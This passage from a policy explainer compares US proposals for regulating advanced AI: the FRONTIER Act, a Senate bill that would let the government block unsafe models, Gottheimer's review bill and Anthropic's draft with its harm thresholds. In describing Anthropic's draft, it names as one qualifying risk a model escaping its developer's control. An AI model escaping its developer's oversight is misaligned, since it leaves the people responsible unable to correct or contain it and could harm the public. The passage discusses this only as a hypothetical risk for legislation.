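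Two other proposals fit less neatly. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, relies on independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and give the government power to block unsafe models. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form AI legislation will now take.

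Gottheimer's bill comes closer to an FDA review than the June order does. However, the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline, whereas an FDA delay keeps a new drug off the market. The bill's default protects developers from a slow or understaffed agency, but it would also let a dangerous model through if reviewers couldn't finish a difficult assessment in time.

Anthropic's draft puts nearly the whole burden of proof on the government. Officials could stop a model only if they could foresee a risk that it would soon kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Anthropic has an interest in making its own models hard to block, though requiring a judge to approve any block would also protect developers from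 arbitrary or political bans. Baker Botts points out that the incidents AI companies have disclosed so far caused no damage on that scale, so the government would probably have to rely on indirect evidence in its first case.
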